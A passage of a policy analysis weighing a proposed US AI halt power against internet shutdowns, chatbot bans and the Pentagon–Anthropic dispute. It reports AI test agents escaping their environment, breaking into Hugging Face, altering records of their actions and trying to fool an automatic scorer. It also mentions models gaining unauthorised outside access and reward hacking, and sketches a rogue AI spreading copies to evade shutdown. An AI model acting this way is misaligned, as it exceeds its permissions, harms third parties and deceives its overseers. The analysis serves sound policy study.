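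Other things also changed, however, so it is uncertain how many of the blocks replaced wider cuts. India's total fell to its lowest since 2017, which could explain the drop in wider cuts even if no government chose a block instead. Conflict-related shutdowns increased, so there might have been more wide cuts if blocks had not been available. The counts also change as researchers find more cases. TechRadar's *2024 was the worst year on record for internet freedoms* gave 71 platform blocks for 2024, six fewer than Access Now's later count, but revisions of that size are too small to explain the rise in blocks.

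Seven countries appeared in Access Now's records for the first time in 2025, and four of them blocked platforms. Albania banned TikTok for a year after one teenager killed another. Lithuania blocked two Russian social networks under EU sanctions. In the United States, TikTok went offline for 14 hours under a national-security law that the Supreme Court had upheld, and returned when Donald Trump signalled that he would delay enforcement. It is hard to imagine any of these three governments shutting down the whole internet for the same reasons.

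None of the three was obviously aimed at dissent, so frequent use is not necessarily abuse. The fourth case, Papua New Guinea's, looks worse because the two days without Facebook coincided with the prime minister's scheduled appearance in a corruption case. Critics suspected the government of suppressing criticism and possibly testing a method for later use. The government would have found it much harder to explain a total blackout as a measure against pornography.

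Narrow measures also tend to last. Venezuela extended the blocks it began in August 2024 on X, Signal and other platforms. Since 2017, Ukraine has blocked the same two Russian networks as Lithuania. By contrast, Angola's shutdown during protests in July 2025 lasted at least three hours, and even the Taliban restored Afghanistan's internet after two days.

A shutdown confined to a small area can last for similar reasons. Equatorial Guinea has kept Annobón, its smallest island, offline since July 2024, after a crackdown on protesters there. Residents have lost nearly everything a national blackout would take from them, including banking and a way to call for help, but there are few of them and the government can manage without their business.

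Nepal is the main counterexample. After its government banned the 26 platforms on 4 September for failing to register, mass protests broke out and grew to cover corruption and the economy. Security forces reportedly killed more than 75 people. The government lifted the ban on 8 September, and the prime minister resigned days later. The ban left the internet running, but it blocked so many of the services people used to talk to each other that it felt much wider to them. Halting one chatbot is closer to Albania's TikTok ban, but halting every leading chatbot at once might provoke a reaction more like Nepal's.

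An order to suspend a few accounts would draw the least opposition of any AI halt. The June 2026 withdrawal brought the government an open letter, a lawsuit and questions from Congress. Suspending 20 customers would probably have brought none of these, especially if the customers couldn't tell a government order from an ordinary suspension. Each customer could move to another company's model, so the harm would be smaller than losing the internet on Annobón. But an official could repeat the order at every company the customers tried.

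Legal rules that require proportionate or least restrictive measures limit how wide each order is, but not how many orders an official gives. The legal trigger for issuing an order has to limit the number. In the AI Kill Switch Act, the trigger would limit emergency orders, but the milder measures might require only a credible risk. That lower bar makes sense in a real emergency, when slowing a model early might avoid shutting it down later, but it would also make the milder measures the easiest to overuse.

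### When one company is not enough

A narrow halt would not stop a system that has copied itself to machines worldwide. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported in September that AI companies were already building emergency brakes, but that researchers didn't know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. One way to slow such a system would be to shut down the internet it uses, and the AI halt would then also be an internet blackout.

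In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), RAND's Michael Vermeer examined three ways of shutting down the global internet. He assumed that a rogue AI had spread, or was about to spread, across the globe and presented an imminent, catastrophic danger. He considered only measures that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice.

The large backbone operators, known as Tier 1 networks, can each reach the whole internet through free agreements with one another. If they all withdrew their routes at once, nearly the entire internet would probably become unreachable. But most of these companies are likely to be outside the United States, monitoring systems might automatically restore the routes, and a capable AI might set up new ones through smaller networks.

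**Disabling names.** The domain name system (DNS) translates website names into the numerical addresses that machines use. Thirteen root servers sit at its top, and 12 organisations run them through nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Vermeer thinks disabling DNS may be the more tractable option. Stored records would keep most names working for about a day. After that, people would struggle to find anything online, but an AI that had saved the numerical addresses could still use them.

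Networks exchange traffic at more than 1,500 sites by one count, and companies have built or planned more than 600 undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchange sites and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites, connections within countries, and large technology companies' private links would keep working.

All three could make it harder for a rogue AI to spread or coordinate its copies, but none would remove it from the machines it already occupied. People would have to do that separately, and organise the work without the internet. Meanwhile, hospitals, emergency services, banks, traffic control and the armed forces would lose systems they depend on. Vermeer also doubts that a capable AI would need the tools that make the internet usable for people, so a shutdown might handicap the defenders more than the attacker, repeating the Thai border problem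 on a global scale.

An agent already running on a machine with its own copy of a model could continue there during an internet shutdown, even if it could no longer reach anything else. Thinh Nguyen's view that shutting down the whole internet is the only sure way to stop an agent is therefore too optimistic.

For critics of government power, the most worrying part of Vermeer's analysis is a smaller shutdown that isolates the United States from the rest of the world. He notes that this might be possible if officials could force every Tier 1 provider based in the country to withdraw its routes. He also thinks that physically disconnecting the exchange sites would probably be infeasible unless engineers first restructured the internet to allow a prompt disconnection. A government that restructured it to prepare for a rogue AI would have built the internet kill switch that Lieberman's critics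 feared in 2010, and could also use it during a protest.

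## Do safety triggers keep the power from being used against dissent?

Governments that cut off the internet during protests usually cite safety, if they give a reason at all. Officials who halt an AI model would cite safety too, so their stated reason would be little evidence of their motive. AI laws could still be harder to misuse if their triggers describe events that dissent doesn't produce. The triggers in the proposed US AI Kill Switch Act mostly describe such events. But they may miss some real dangers, and in other ways they are so loose that an official might often be able to choose which of several companies to halt.

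### Stated reasons and evident ones

Access Now classifies a shutdown by what was happening at the time, such as a protest, an election or a war. Rosson and Anthonio report that officials publicly acknowledged only 33% of the 64 shutdowns during protests and political instability in 2025. They treat India as an exception because its law requires officials to publish shutdown orders. Officials who did acknowledge a shutdown said it protected national security or public safety. Most of these shutdowns accompanied protests against the government or by opposition parties.

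Schneier on Security describes four large shutdowns in the autumn of 2025, nationwide in Tanzania and Cameroon and regional in Pakistan and Nigeria. It reports that the authorities gave no justification in all but one, so silence was more common than a false reason. A government that stays silent can also let people assume a technical fault, and the Internet Society (2026) reports that deliberate cuts are getting harder to tell from infrastructure failures.

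A shutdown that coincides with a protest is evidence of a motive, but not proof. Protests can turn violent, and an official may want both to prevent bloodshed and to silence the opposition. Access Now also campaigns against shutdowns and is not inclined to give governments the benefit of the doubt. Its count of 70 shutdowns that coincided with grave human rights abuses is stronger evidence, because each case requires evidence of violence, such as murder or torture, in the same area during the shutdown. It is hard to believe that a shutdown protects the public while security forces are killing people during it.

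An older dataset covers many more kinds of interference. *When Do States Disconnect Their Digital Networks?* (Howard, Agarwal and Hussain, 2010, updated 2011) records 566 incidents in 101 countries from 1995 to early 2011, drawn from news reports, specialist blogs and experts. It assigns each incident one reason. The table groups the counts for these reasons.

| Reason as coded | Democracies | Authoritarian states | All states |
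|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting authority (leaders, elections, national security, propaganda, dissent) | 76 (34%) | 101 (35%) | 203 (36%) |
| Preserving the public good (morals, children, crime, culture, privacy, racial harmony) | 100 (45%) | 79 (27%) | 193 (34%) |
| Unknown, denied or blamed on a system failure | 47 (21%) | 110 (38%) | 170 (30%) |
| Total | 223 | 290 | 566 |

The last column includes emerging democracies and fragile states. National security was the coded reason for 13% of incidents in democracies and 12% in authoritarian states, so it barely distinguished the two. The clearest differences were in child protection, where democracies accounted for 30 of the 32 incidents, and propaganda, where authoritarian states accounted for 24 of the 30.

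These figures need some caution because only 49 of the incidents involved shutting down a full network, and many were arrests or blocked websites. Turkey, one of the three countries with the most incidents, counted as a democracy. The totals also vary by version. A companion report, *The Dictators' Digital Dilemma* (Howard, Agarwal and Hussain, 2011), lists 606 incidents in 99 countries.

The biggest problem is that the codes mix what governments said with what other people thought they were doing. *Disconnecting digital networks* (Franke 2012) calls the codes "self-professed reasons", but 27 incidents are labelled "mitigating dissidence", a reason few governments profess. Howard and colleagues say they sometimes relied on third parties' reports when a state denied interfering. In 1999, for example, Haiti's government cut off thousands of people and said it was punishing their ISP for selling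 telephone cards and international calls. The researchers describe this as an alleged attempt to silence dissent.

A safety order can affect far more people than it should even when officials sincerely believe in the reason for it. In December 1995, during a police investigation into child pornography, German prosecutors demanded that the online service CompuServe block sexual material. CompuServe had about 220,000 German subscribers but could not block the material for them alone, so it cut off some 200 discussion groups for all four million of its subscribers worldwide. Anthropic withdrew Fable from everyone in 2026 for much the same technical reason.

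### Why AI is a less convenient pretext

An official who wants to stop a demonstration can fairly easily cite public safety, because the demonstration itself might become dangerous, and that risk satisfies the law. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the official would have to wait for an unrelated failure of an AI system or falsely claim that one had happened.

He would also gain less from the order, since people can still talk to each other without a chatbot. Activists do use AI to translate, draft leaflets or read long leaked documents, and a halt would slow that work.

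Outsiders can check claims about an AI model's conduct more easily than claims about a crowd's. No one can rerun a protest with the internet on to see whether it would have turned violent, but a model can leave records of its instructions, its actions and the systems it contacted, which specialists can read afterwards. These records help only if someone outside the government and the company gets to see them, and reading them may take weeks.

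### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, is the best evidence that a loss of control can be a real technical danger. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, without the safeguards it uses for customers. Agents running on those models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI (2026) says the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype it never meant to release.

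Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the sequence:

- **May:** activity that led up to the breach began.
- **8 July:** the main part of the attack began.
- **11–13 July:** the attack peaked.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's own data.
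- **19 July:** an internal monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert.
- **20 July:** OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.
- **21 July:** OpenAI said so publicly.

Hugging Face, the victim, contained the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company detected the intrusion and analysed it largely with its own AI. A Wall Street Journal report, cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, says the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, with help from a Chinese open-weight model.

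A government order could hardly have come in time to stop the attack. The AI Kill Switch Act would have the Secretary of Homeland Security address an order to the company whose system caused the incident, but nobody knew which company that was until 20 July, about a week after the attack ended. The bill would also give a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, in this case until 4 August. A separate bill by Representative Moran, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would shorten that to seven days, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), but that would still have been too late.

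The Secretary could in theory have halted every large American model while the attacker was unknown. The halt might not have applied to the test, because the bill covers systems that companies offer to others. It would also have taken commercial models away from people defending their networks. Hugging Face could have kept working only because it was running open models itself.

Earlier detection would have helped much more than a government order. OpenAI acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. If it had noticed them, it could have stopped the test without waiting for a Secretary to consult two other officials. An order is most useful when a company knows what its system is doing and refuses to stop it, and there is no sign that OpenAI did this.

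The explanation of the incident also changed after the first reports. In July OpenAI said that the agents were looking for the answers to their test. In August two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, analysed about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts and concluded that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Both accounts describe a serious loss of control, but an official who had to choose a proportionate measure in the first few days would have had the wrong explanation of the agents' aim.

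### Two events and one definition

The bill's sponsors had both of the summer's events in mind. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) gives the June 2026 order and the Hugging Face breach as background. It isn't clear that the bill's definition of a covered incident fits either one.

| Part of the definition | June 2026 jailbreak | Hugging Face incident |
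|---|---|---|
| Interference with a shutdown instruction | No | None reported |
| Unintended conduct causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage | No | No deaths; damage on that scale not shown |
| Concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | No | Probably |
| Loss of control | Probably not | Yes |
| Outside red-teaming or other structured testing | Doubtful | Open to dispute |

In June a person got Fable to misbehave, and neither Anthropic nor the government claimed that the model was pursuing its own aim. Researchers found the bypass, so the incident may count as red-teaming.

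An aggressive lawyer could still argue that a model that helps a criminal counts as a loss of control. The U.S. House of Representatives text refers to goals that the "developer or operator" did not intend, but does not define an operator. If Anthropic is both the developer and the operator, and the user is neither, then the model is pursuing a goal that Anthropic never intended. But the text's examples suggest that the drafters meant a model that escapes its owner's control, not one that follows a criminal customer's instructions.

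If the jailbreak falls outside the definition, the bill would not have authorised an order in June, although its sponsors offered it as a better route than export law. The bill also wouldn't repeal the export rules. An official who can choose between a strict trigger in one law and a loose one in another will presumably use the loose one. A carefully written safety trigger therefore protects companies and their customers only if officials can't use other laws to get the same result.

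The agents' conduct in the Hugging Face incident fits the definition well, since they pursued a goal OpenAI had not intended and altered records of their own actions. But they did it during a test, and the bill has an exemption for testing. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion piece against the bill, argues that this exemption "excludes the exact scenarios" that prompted legislators to act.

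That reading may be too pessimistic. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and Hugging Face's servers were not part of OpenAI's environment. The exemption presumably exists so that companies can safely provoke bad behaviour and learn from it, which doesn't justify exempting an attack on another company. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that the test was still running, with a plan and a scorer, even after the agents had left its environment.

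Anthropic's incidents make it harder to tell what the red-teaming exemption covers. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three cases since April in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies. A contractor had mistakenly given the models internet access, so they had not broken out. The exemption might not apply because their environment was never properly controlled, even though they had done less to escape than OpenAI's models had. Congress could remove much of this confusion by exempting only conduct that stays inside the test environment.

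### Incidents without harm

Three of the four kinds of covered incident require no harm, so that officials can act early. But a lower threshold means more events qualify, so the outcome depends more on which ones an official decides to pursue.

The sponsors describe the power more narrowly than the text does. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu says it is for a system "that can cause catastrophic harm", but the definition of a covered incident does not include that condition. Lieu has also described the power more broadly than the text does. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that he said in October that people must be able to turn off a model that "goes rogue" or has "capabilities you did not expect". An unexpected capability is not a covered incident under the July text, and developers regularly find unexpected capabilities in new models.

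Companies have reported behaviour close to the definition several times in 2026. Besides the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's three cases, OpenAI disclosed that its models had got into a few accounts on other services during other evaluations. Forlini quotes OpenAI as calling its work against reward hacking "a constant effort". In reward hacking, a model earns a high score in a way its trainers did not intend, which is close to pursuing an unintended goal. This often happens in training, and the bill exempts testing without mentioning training. A Secretary who read the definition literally might call some routine training failures covered incidents, at least in a system already on sale.

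Most of the publicly reported cases arose in tests, so nobody knows how many incidents a year would count. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that each of the five largest developers has one qualifying incident a month on average, at random times. A particular developer would then have a 95% chance (1 − e⁻³) of having had at least one in the past three months, and the chance that all five had would be 77%. An official who wanted to act against a particular company could nearly always find an incident to cite. If the law also required serious harm, and each company had such an incident once in ten years on average, the chance for a particular company would fall to about 2.5%. Both rates are invented, but the gap between them would be large under almost any plausible assumptions.

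The official could also read the unclear exemption for testing broadly for a company he likes and narrowly for one he doesn't. Because companies must report covered incidents, the most candid company would give him the most grounds for halting its model. Threatening one company and sparing another for gain is different from silencing critics, but the same loose wording makes both easier.

The bill's proportionality requirement would help. A Secretary could not easily defend a complete shutdown just because a model had once hidden a failed calculation. The bill sets no limit on how old an incident may be, but a drastic response to an old one would be hard to justify as proportionate.

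According to WLRN, the FRONTIER Act's trigger is an "imminent catastrophic risk," so a small lapse would not be enough to meet it. But a company may find it harder to disprove a predicted risk than to show that an event never happened. A trigger that required both a specific event and a serious continuing danger would be harder to abuse than a trigger that required either alone, but it would also take longer to satisfy in a real emergency.

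### When the complaint is about what a chatbot produces

On 9 July 2025 a Turkish court, Ankara's 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace, blocked some content from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Authorities said it had insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Turkey's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk and religious values, according to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025). Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) reports that Yaman Akdeniz, a specialist in internet law, put the number of affected posts at about 50.

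A second Turkish order followed in September 2025, against Grok's account on the social network X. It relied on a law that allows restrictions to protect national security and public order, according to Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok's X account*. X had not enforced the order when Bianet published its report, which says the earlier ban was not implemented either. The order would have left the chatbot built into X available but stopped people from mentioning Grok in a post to bring it into a public conversation, where other users are most likely to see its answers.

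In January 2026, by contrast, governments blocked Grok because users were getting it to make sexualised images of women and children without their consent. Berry (2026) reports in *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* that Indonesia blocked the chatbot on Saturday 10 January and Malaysia followed that weekend. Ng and Tarigan (2026) report in *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* that they were the first countries to block it altogether. The Philippines later did the same.

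Malaysia's communications regulator wrote to X before the block. It said X's replies of 7 and 9 January relied on users to report bad images and did not address the risks in the tool's design, Marketing-Interactive reports. The block was to last until X had effective safeguards. On 1 February, Indonesia said it would restore access "conditionally" after X promised to comply with its laws, according to AFP's *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026).

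All these governments called the output harmful, but the July order in Turkey protected the president from insult, while the January blocks protected private people from having sexual images made of them. The restrictions also differ in what would end them. X could satisfy the Malaysian regulator by preventing one kind of image, and Grok could still criticise the government, whereas satisfying the Turkish court would mean stopping Grok from insulting the people in power. The Turkish case is therefore at least partly suppression of criticism, even though some of Grok's posts were merely abusive and the July order left most of its content alone.

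The January blocks on Grok look like blunt but ordinary regulation. The images were real, the complaint was specific, and governments with very different politics shared it. But not every order about indecent images is trustworthy, as Papua New Guinea's suspiciously timed Facebook shutdown suggests.

None of these cases would be a covered incident under a sensible reading of the US bill, because Turkey objected to opinions and users had asked for the images. A trigger limited to machine behaviour therefore excludes both Turkey's illegitimate complaint and the legitimate one about sexual deepfakes. Legislators who want to act against the deepfakes will be tempted to widen the trigger, but each kind of content they add would bring the halt power closer to the laws that governments already use against their critics. A separate law on such images would be safer than a broader emergency power.

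An official might also try to apply the existing wording to speech. If a chatbot insults a politician, its developer will probably say the insult was unintended. The official could then describe the insult as the pursuit of an unintended goal, and an election campaign as a "high-stakes context", which the bill leaves undefined. Judges would probably reject that argument, since giving rude answers is very different from disabling a shutdown mechanism. Still, it is the most direct way to use the bill's safety language to control political speech, and Congress could prevent it by stating that the content of lawful speech is never a covered incident.

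### Is access to a model protected speech?

Some orders might also violate the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. People have a right to receive information as well as to express it, so the argument for protection does not require a model to have rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred the post office from delivering foreign communist propaganda unless the recipient asked for it. Someone who asks a model a question is also seeking information, and may use the answer to write a speech or a news article. The developer also makes choices about what the model will say, somewhat as an editor does. On this view, a government that halts the model stops a great deal of lawful speech to prevent a small amount of harm.

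Supporters of a halt power can reply that it targets what a system does rather than what it says. A publisher has no right to break into other people's computers, and neither does a model that also writes essays. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court allowed New York authorities to close a bookshop because people were using it for prostitution. The closure also stopped the sale of books, but the books were not the reason for it. The government could make the same argument for halting a model that had attacked a hospital's network.

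Courts haven't settled how far either argument goes. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death, said she was not prepared at that stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech. In January 2025 the Supreme Court assumed that the law against TikTok's Chinese ownership raised a First Amendment question. It upheld the law because the government's concern was data collection by a foreign adversary, not what people said in their videos. The decision affected about 170 million American users, which suggests that a large audience won't protect a service if judges accept that the government's reason is unrelated to expression.

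The reply is convincing for something like the Hugging Face attack but much weaker for an order like Turkey's, where the words themselves were the offence. The June 2026 order falls between the two. The government objected to what Fable could help someone do, but that help came as text and code, and the order also cut off every other kind of answer.

Two justices in *Arcara* added that the case would have been different if officials had used the prostitution as a pretext for closing a shop because they disliked its books. An American judge reviewing a halt order could therefore ask why the official really gave it, whatever the statute says about safety. That inquiry is most useful in countries whose judges are willing to doubt the government. It may offer less protection in Turkey, where a court issued the order against Grok.

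## Can the power be used to pressure companies or disadvantage rivals?

An official can win concessions from a company by threatening a halt order without issuing one. A judge would find such a threat harder to examine than a pretextual order, because it may be made by phone and leave no document. There is some reason to worry about this, because in August 2026 a federal judge found that the US government had unlawfully used a different power to retaliate against Anthropic during a dispute over military use of the company's models.

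### How a threat works without an order

A company facing such a threat can give in, which costs it *C*, or refuse and risk an order that would cost it *L*. The probability that the official follows through is *p*. A company that cares only about money gives in when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. The official then never has to give the order, so the threat won't show up in a count of orders.

The AI Kill Switch Act's highest fine for defying an order, $20 million a day, is small compared with Anthropic's sales. In May 2026 the company said its run rate, which projects a year's revenue from recent sales, had passed $47 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*. That is about $129 million a day, more than six times the fine. Actual sales over the first half of the year were lower, at a little over $16 billion according to TuttoTech's *Anthropic verso il Nasdaq*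 (2026), or about $88 million a day, but that is still more than four times the fine. If the fine were the only penalty, Anthropic could ignore an order to stop all its models and keep most of its revenue.

A company would lose less revenue from an order against one model than from a complete shutdown. Suppose the model brings in 30% of revenue, and customers move half of that spending to the company's older models when it is halted. The company then loses 15% of its revenue, or about $19 million a day, which is slightly less than the fine. Running the model also costs money, so the company would profit even less from defying the order. The proposed fine is therefore high enough to enforce a narrow order, but not a complete shutdown.

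Few companies would choose to pay the fine rather than obey, however. The Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the order, and executives who ignored the court could go to jail. Customers might also avoid a supplier openly defying the government. So it is reasonable to assume that the company would obey an order, and to ask how much it would give up to avoid one. The table uses the May run rate and a halt of 18 days, the length of the June 2026 restrictions. The probabilities are invented.

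| Halt threatened | Loss per day | Loss over 18 days | Largest concession worth making if *p* = 10% | If *p* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | $19 million | $348 million | $35 million | $174 million |
| All models | $129 million | $2.3 billion | $232 million | $1.2 billion |

Threatening to halt one of a company's models can put more pressure on the company than threatening to halt all of them, because the smaller threat is easier to believe. Halting every model would disrupt so many businesses that the company may doubt any official would do it. A 5% chance of losing all its models for 18 days has an expected cost of $116 million, which is less than the expected cost of a 50% chance of losing one model.

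The losses may also outlast the halt, because some customers won't come back and investors may hesitate. After the June order, FutureSearch, a forecasting company, cut its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would sell shares to the public before 21 May 2027 from about 88% to about 78%. It reasoned that Anthropic would have to disclose that the government could switch off its main product, and that regulators would take longer over the paperwork. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. But the company couldn't know that in June, and with a sale of that size ahead, it had reason to give something up to avoid even a small chance of delay.

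A concession is worth less to a company if the official can demand more later. Suppose the chance of an order against one model is 50% if the company refuses and 20% if it concedes. Conceding then removes 30 percentage points of risk, which is worth $104 million, compared with $174 million if it removed the risk entirely. A government known for repeating its demands would get less from each threat, unless the law stopped it from using the same incident twice.

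Regulators often get faults repaired by threatening a penalty, and this is legitimate. It becomes abuse when the concession has little to do with the danger. Anthropic's new classifier in June addressed the jailbreak that officials had complained about. If officials had also demanded that Anthropic drop its restrictions on military use, which were already in bitter dispute, that demand would have been unrelated to the jailbreak.

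### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Around September 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its terms limiting military use and permit "all lawful uses", The Washington Times (2026) reports. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human choosing the target.

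The Pentagon's concern was reasonable. Armed forces don't normally let a supplier veto lawful uses of its equipment, and a model that refuses a task during an operation could get people killed. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later described the limits more broadly than Anthropic did, saying they also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

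A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can usually buy from someone else. President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went much further against Anthropic on 27 February and 3 March 2026, as the US District Court for the Northern District of California recounts. They designated the company a supply chain risk, told every federal agency to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The Pentagon had never applied that designation to an American company, according to the R Street Institute.

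Most of the pressure came from the ban on contractors. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO* reports that government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue. At the May rate, that is less than $470 million a year. But many large companies do some work for the Pentagon, and they would readily give up Claude to keep their defence contracts. Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in missed business, though it had an incentive to make that estimate high. The prospectus for its share sale warned that the dispute might lead customers to delay purchases, forgo them or demand extra protection in their contracts, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*.

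Justice Department lawyers described a narrower measure in court, saying that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a law firm's summary. But a company that had already dropped Claude to be safe wouldn't necessarily start using it again because of a statement in a legal brief.

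On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the designation. Reason's *Government Actions Against Anthropic Are 'Classic First Amendment Retaliation'* (2026) quotes her as writing that the government seemed to be acting out of "a desire to make an example of Anthropic for its public stance". At that stage she had to decide only whether Anthropic was likely to win. On 27 August she ruled for the company outright, finding that the government had retaliated against protected speech and denied Anthropic a fair procedure. She called the government's record of its reasons "slim". MeriTalk reports that her order left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier by lawful means.

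The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a separate government purchasing law, 41 U.S.C. 4713. Its determination was dated 3 March but did not reach Anthropic until 19 March, according to a court brief by Anthropic (2026). The company challenged the designation in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. The court refused to suspend it in April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September.

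Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and contractually authorised, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but held that its conduct mattered more than its motives. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

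Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Her reading seems better, because Congress aimed the power at suppliers a hostile party might use against the government. Anthropic had told the Pentagon what Claude wouldn't do, so the Pentagon could plan around it. If an open restriction is a security risk, the label could fit any American supplier that limits how the government uses its product, a point also made in National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

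Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority's rule gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably grant one, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

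Both rulings were in force that month, so Anthropic had won one case but still had the label. When a government has two overlapping powers, it can still use one if a court blocks the other. The same would be true of halt orders if the AI Kill Switch Act became law alongside the export rules.

The pressure had not worked by November. The day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk and complained that it still refused the uses the Pentagon wanted. Anthropic may have expected giving in to cost it more than the lost business, perhaps because customers and employees valued the restrictions. Its leaders may also have believed in the restrictions, which a calculation in dollars doesn't capture. Another company with less money or weaker convictions might have given in before the dispute became public.

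### Was the June order part of the same fight?

Hegseth was pleased with the June 2026 order. According to Fortune (2026), he posted that weekend that his department had "kicked Anthropic out of our building—forever" and that every passing day proved it right. The remark shows hostility, but it is weak evidence about what led to the order. The Commerce Department issued the order, not the Pentagon, and Hegseth would probably have celebrated any trouble for Anthropic whether or not he had helped cause it.

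The absence of similar orders against other companies is better evidence. Three days after the letter, Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to put such controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. Frazier points out in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* (2026) that if officials really thought the restrictions were necessary, they should have sent letters to the other developers too. In Anthropic's tests, several competing models could do what the Amazon researchers had got Fable to do.

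An innocent explanation is possible here as well. In the first days, officials had a report about one company's model, and Anthropic had advertised that model's unusual skill at hacking. They might have acted on that report and meant to look at the other models later. But the longer they knew about the others and did nothing, the weaker that explanation became. Later in June, however, a competitor restricted the release of its new models at the government's request. This suggests that officials were worried about such models in general but were gentler with a company they got on with.

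The way the order ended suggests that officials weren't using it to win the Pentagon's argument. Anthropic's published commitments covered jailbreaks, early access for testing and joint research. None concerned autonomous weapons or surveillance, and Anthropic kept its limits on both. If officials wanted to use Fable to change the contract terms, they gave it back without getting those changes. Michael had also said in May that Anthropic's Mythos model was "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling, so at least one senior critic of the company had distinguished the national security issue from the contract dispute before the order.

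The order could also have been a punishment, which would not require Anthropic to concede anything. An official who wanted to hurt the company would have done so once the models were offline, and could then have lifted the order 18 days later. Sacks denied any connection, and no public document shows one. Judge Lin's finding makes retaliation by the same administration easier to believe, but it concerned other officials acting under other laws. Most likely, a real worry about cyberattacks set off the order, and bad relations made officials quicker to give it and less interested in Anthropic's side. A fairer procedure would have prevented much of the damage in that case too.

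### Helping a competitor

Halting a company benefits its competitors, whatever the motive. In the single-model example above, customers keep half of their spending on the model with the company and move the other half, $348 million over 18 days, mainly to its rivals. A rival could therefore afford to spend a good deal on seeking a halt order, by lobbying or by looking for faults in the company's models and reporting them.

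A rival's reports can be useful because its engineers know where to look, but officials would need to check them and run the same test on the rival's own model. The Amazon report in June is not a clear case of a company trying to hurt a rival. Amazon had invested in Anthropic and rented it computing power, so it stood to lose from the halt, and nobody has shown that its researchers wanted one.

An official may also want to favour a company that hasn't asked him to. He can do so indirectly, by overlooking its incidents and acting on those of its rivals. The other developers then have a reason to stay on good terms with him. If four of the five largest developers accept a demand and the official halts the fifth's model because it refused, its customers can switch to the other four.

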